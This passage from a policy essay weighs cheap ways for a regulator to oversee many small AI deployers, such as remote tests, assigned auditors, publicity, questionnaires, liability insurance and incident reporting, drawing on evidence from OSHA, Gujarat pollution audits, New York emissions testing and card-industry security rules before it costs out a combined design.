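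An AI regulator would have no injury records to start from. It could use remote test results, complaints and the type of product to predict which deployers needed a visit, and then check those predictions against what inspectors found. It would still have to choose some firms at random. Otherwise it would have no inspection results for firms it had predicted were safe, and a firm that worked out how the predictions were made could avoid inspection indefinitely.

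### Publishing what inspectors find

In 2009 OSHA began sending a press release to local newspapers and the trade press whenever the penalties from an inspection passed a cutoff, which was $40,000 in most regions. It did not announce the cutoff. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) uses the cutoff to measure the effect of publicity, because workplaces just above it should otherwise resemble those just below. After a press release about one workplace, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at others in the same industry within five kilometres. To achieve the same improvement, OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections, which would have cost about $714,000 at $3,400 each.

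The figure of 210 inspections is uncertain. Johnson's 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming* gave a conservative estimate of at least 40. But even 40 would have cost $136,000, far more than a press release.

Whether publicity would work as well on AI deployers depends on who reads it. According to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), workplaces improved where unions were strong but not where they were weak, probably because bad publicity gives workers more leverage and unions help them use it. Johnson's 2022 slides on *Regulation by Shaming* also report larger effects in areas with robust local newspapers. Parents who subscribe to a tutoring app have no union, but a school district or an app store could put similar pressure on the firm. Publicity would have little effect on a toymaker that nobody can identify. A mistaken report could ruin an honest small firm,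 so the regulator should repeat a test and let the firm reply before naming it.

### Auditors who need the firm's business

A regulator without enough inspectors can make firms hire outside auditors. The Indian state of Gujarat did this for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid an average of 24,000 rupees. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. In 29% of cases, auditors reported that pollution was below the legal limit when it was above it.

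In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed the auditing system for about half of 473 plants. They assigned auditors at random and paid them 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund. Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been closer to the engineers'.

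Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants also cut their pollution, and the dirtiest plants cut it the most. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not simply come from hiring more honest auditors.

The experiment could not show which change mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, for example, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with some repeat measurements. The experiment also lasted only two years, so it could not show whether plants and auditors would eventually find new ways to collude.

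Vehicle testing in New York State shows that competition for customers can make testers more lenient, even when the government fixes the price of a test. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 garages and other facilities. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars failed, this means about one failing car in 100 passed instead.

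Better repairs or cars that pass more easily do not readily explain the pattern. Facilities that tested only their own fleets did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours. The effect appeared in cars built before 2001, whose tests were easier to manipulate, but hardly at all in newer ones. New garages responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. They were stricter than established garages when they had no competitors nearby, but Bennett and colleagues' estimates imply that they became more lenient than established garages once they had about five.

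AI certification has similar weaknesses. A firm that wants a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, chooses and pays its certifier. The certifier checks the firm's procedures, so a certificate doesn't show how a tutoring app answers a frightened child. The EU's AI Act lets the makers of most high-risk systems assess themselves, and when it requires an outside assessor, the maker usually chooses and pays that assessor. If many certifiers compete for small customers, new certifiers will be under particular pressure to pass the firms they check.

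New York City's audit law also makes violations hard to detect. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use certain automated hiring tools have had to get a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found only 18 published audits. Because the law leaves employers to decide whether their tools are covered, some of the rest may have broken the law and others may have had no duty to publish. A regulator cannot tell which without investigating each one.

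An AI regulator could copy Gujarat's experiment by assigning auditors, paying them from a levy and repeating a fifth of their work. It could also test every audited product remotely for about $57. If an auditor reported that an app responded properly to users in distress, but the app ignored a test message in which a child said she was being hurt, the regulator would know to examine that auditor.

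### What the payment card industry asks of small shops

Merchants that accept the major payment cards have to follow the industry's data security standard, PCI DSS. It covers millions of merchants without a large inspectorate. A qualified assessor normally reviews each merchant that has more than six million transactions a year with one card brand, and does so yearly. Most smaller merchants fill in a questionnaire about their own security, and many also need a remote scan of their systems every three months. Card companies can fine a merchant's bank for violations, and the bank can pass the fine on to the merchant or stop handling its payments.

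The length of the questionnaire depends on what the merchant does with card numbers. An online shop that leaves them entirely to a payment company answers a few dozen questions, while one that stores them itself answers more than 200. This gives small shops a reason to leave the riskiest work to a specialist. An AI regulator could create the same incentive with a short questionnaire for deployers that keep an approved host's filters switched on and a longer one for those that train a model further and run it themselves.

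Many merchants do not comply with the payment card standard. Verizon, which assesses companies against it, reported that 55.4% of the organisations it examined were fully compliant at an interim check in 2016, 27.9% in 2019 and 43.4% in 2020. Most of these organisations were large enough to hire an assessor, so small merchants that assess themselves may do worse.

Rahaman, Wang and Yao's *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2019) tested the remote scans by building an online shop with deliberate security flaws. None of the six scanning services tested fully followed the rules, and some certified the shop while it still had major flaws. A separate scan of 1,203 real shopping sites found at least one violation on 86% of them. The violations varied in seriousness, and there might have been many more without the standard, but a questionnaire clearly doesn't ensure that its answers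 are true.

Remote tests could check some of the answers. If the tutoring firm ticked a box saying that its app alerts parents when a child mentions self-harm, a tester could pose as a child, mention self-harm and wait for the alert. If no alert came, the regulator would need to prove only that the firm had made a false statement, which is easier than proving that the app was unsafe. Tiers should depend on what the app is used for as well as how many customers it has. A companion app for lonely teenagers may need more scrutiny with 500 users than a recipe app with five million.

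### Paying for harm afterwards

Liability costs a regulator almost nothing per deployer, because victims bring the cases. New EU product liability rules count software, including AI, as a product, and apply to products that firms put on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The harm can include medically recognised psychological damage. Courts can order a firm to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

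A family could sue the tutoring firm and, if the model was defective, the model's developer. Being able to sue the developer would help with Shavell's problem of the firm that has only $30,000 to lose. But the developer would probably owe nothing if the harm happened because nobody at the tutoring firm read an alert. A developer that releases free, open-source software outside any commercial activity is exempt, so the family may be able to sue only the small firm using it. The rules also do little about harm that a family never connects to the app.

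Insurance could pay victims when a small firm cannot, but American insurers are preparing to exclude AI from ordinary policies. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and other harms from a business's general liability policy. More insurers are filing with state regulators to use these exclusions.

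Other policies don't mention AI, so insurers and customers may dispute claims, according to a report described in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). The head of the insurance broker Marsh warned that a broad AI exclusion could also create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). A tutoring firm might pay for liability insurance for years and learn only after an accident that its policy did not cover its AI tutor.

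Some insurers are starting to sell standalone AI policies. From January 2027, Cowbell will offer one to American businesses that use AI agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). The policy covers "AI Incidents", including unsafe outputs, and may pay damages if someone is physically injured after relying on one. It may also pay to correct a bad answer and notify the people who received it, which gives a firm less reason to hide the error. But it may cover some fines too, where the law allows, and a fine does little to deter a firm if the insurer pays it, unless the firm's premium then rises.

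Insurers could also provide oversight by charging careful firms lower premiums. Shavell found that compulsory insurance encourages care when insurers can observe it, so insurers would need to see the regulator's remote test results and any audits. Making insurance compulsory before enough insurers offered it would force small firms to close.

### Making firms report failures

Firms often learn about harm before anyone else, so regulators could require them to report it. Under the EU's AI Act, makers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, but this duty may not cover a tutoring app used at home.

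Reporting a failure takes a few hours, so even a small firm can do it, but firms have a reason not to report if the regulator punishes every failure it hears about. The most honest firms would then be punished most. The US aviation regulator reduces this problem by normally waiving the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA. An AI regulator could similarly reduce fines for firms that promptly report a fault and fix it.

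A regulator could also use testers to estimate how many failures firms leave out of their reports. Without this check, it might take a lack of reports to mean that firms' products are safe. Suppose testers posing as parents complain to firms about 200 confirmed failures that the rules require firms to report. If only 50 appear in the firms' reports, the firms are probably reporting about a quarter of the failures that customers tell them about.

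### Whether compliance costs would entrench large firms

Fixed costs take a larger share of revenue at small firms. A firm with 1,000 pupils who each pay $100 a year would spend 5% of its revenue on a $5,000 yearly audit. Large companies can therefore benefit from expensive rules even when the rules do little for safety, and ignoring this when they ask for regulation would be naive.

Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, suggests that regulation can greatly reduce the number of products on the market. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. It estimated that the law led about a third of available apps to leave the market, and that the number of new apps fell by half after it took effect. Some of the apps that left may have misused people's data, and removing those was part of the law's purpose.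 But the apps that nobody launched would probably have included useful ones, and a regulator would never hear complaints about their absence.

Safety rules can also help small firms. A trustworthy public test result helps a careful but unknown firm more than a famous one, because customers have no other reason to trust the unknown firm. The test would have to be cheap, however, and more reliable than a badge the firm paid for.

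A regulator can also reduce costs for small firms without exempting them from the rules. It could publish free test conversations, accept one set of records for several purposes, and charge levies in proportion to revenue. A complete exemption would be riskier, because it would remove oversight from the firms with the least to lose, and larger firms could split up to qualify.

### One design and its weakest points

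| Method | Cost of one more deployer | What it finds best | How a firm can cheat | Burden on small firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote test | About $57 | Frequent bad answers | Recognise the tester | Very light |
| Assigned audit | Perhaps $5,000 | Poor records, staffing and data handling | Prepare for the visit or win over the auditor | Heavy, unless a levy pays |
| Questionnaire | A few hours of the firm's time | Basic tasks the firm had overlooked | Give false answers | Light |
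| Publicity | Almost nothing | Nothing itself, but makes other findings matter more | Return under a new name | Severe if the finding is wrong |
| Liability and insurance | The firm's premium | Harm that a victim can trace | Own very little | Heavy if insurance is scarce |
| Incident report | A few hours per incident | Failures the firm knows about | Stay silent | Light |

The cheap methods cover every firm but reveal little about what happens inside it, so a sensible design would use them to decide where to use the expensive ones. App stores, hosts and payment companies would ask each deployer for a registration number. To get one, the deployer would fill in a short questionnaire about its users, model, host and safeguards. The regulator would test every product remotely at least once a year, without warning, and require firms to report serious failures.

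The regulator would also order 500 audits a year, 400 at firms where it expected them to do the most good and 100 at firms chosen at random. It would assign the auditors, pay them from a levy and send its own inspectors to repeat 100 of the audits. If a firm failed to fix a serious fault by the deadline, the regulator would publish the result and could order the product off the market. Firms with high-risk products would also need insurance, once they could buy it at a reasonable price.

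Including the remote tests, this would cost about $3.3 million a year, or $330 per deployer, if each audit cost $5,000 and each repeat visit cost $2,500. Running the register and handling appeals would add to that. If the 10,000 deployers had an average revenue of $1 million, a levy of 0.033% of revenue would raise the $3.3 million. A tutoring firm with revenue of $100,000 would pay $33.

The design is weakest against neglect that customers can't see. With 500 audits a year among 10,000 deployers, the average firm has a 5% annual chance of being audited. By the earlier calculation for inspections, the penalty would then have to exceed $800,000 to deter neglect, which no small tutoring firm could pay. The test complaints would catch firms that ignore parents, but not a firm that answers every parent and never looks for children in distress.

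Testing is also poor at catching rare failures. Twenty test conversations will almost never reveal a fault that affects one child in 100,000, unless many products share it. The regulator would have to rely on incident reports to find such faults, and families may not know that the app was responsible.

The register would also omit deployers that no gatekeeper can reach, such as the owner of a free app that runs on a home computer. If the regulator found the app and ordered it offline, the owner could put the same software on a new website the next day.
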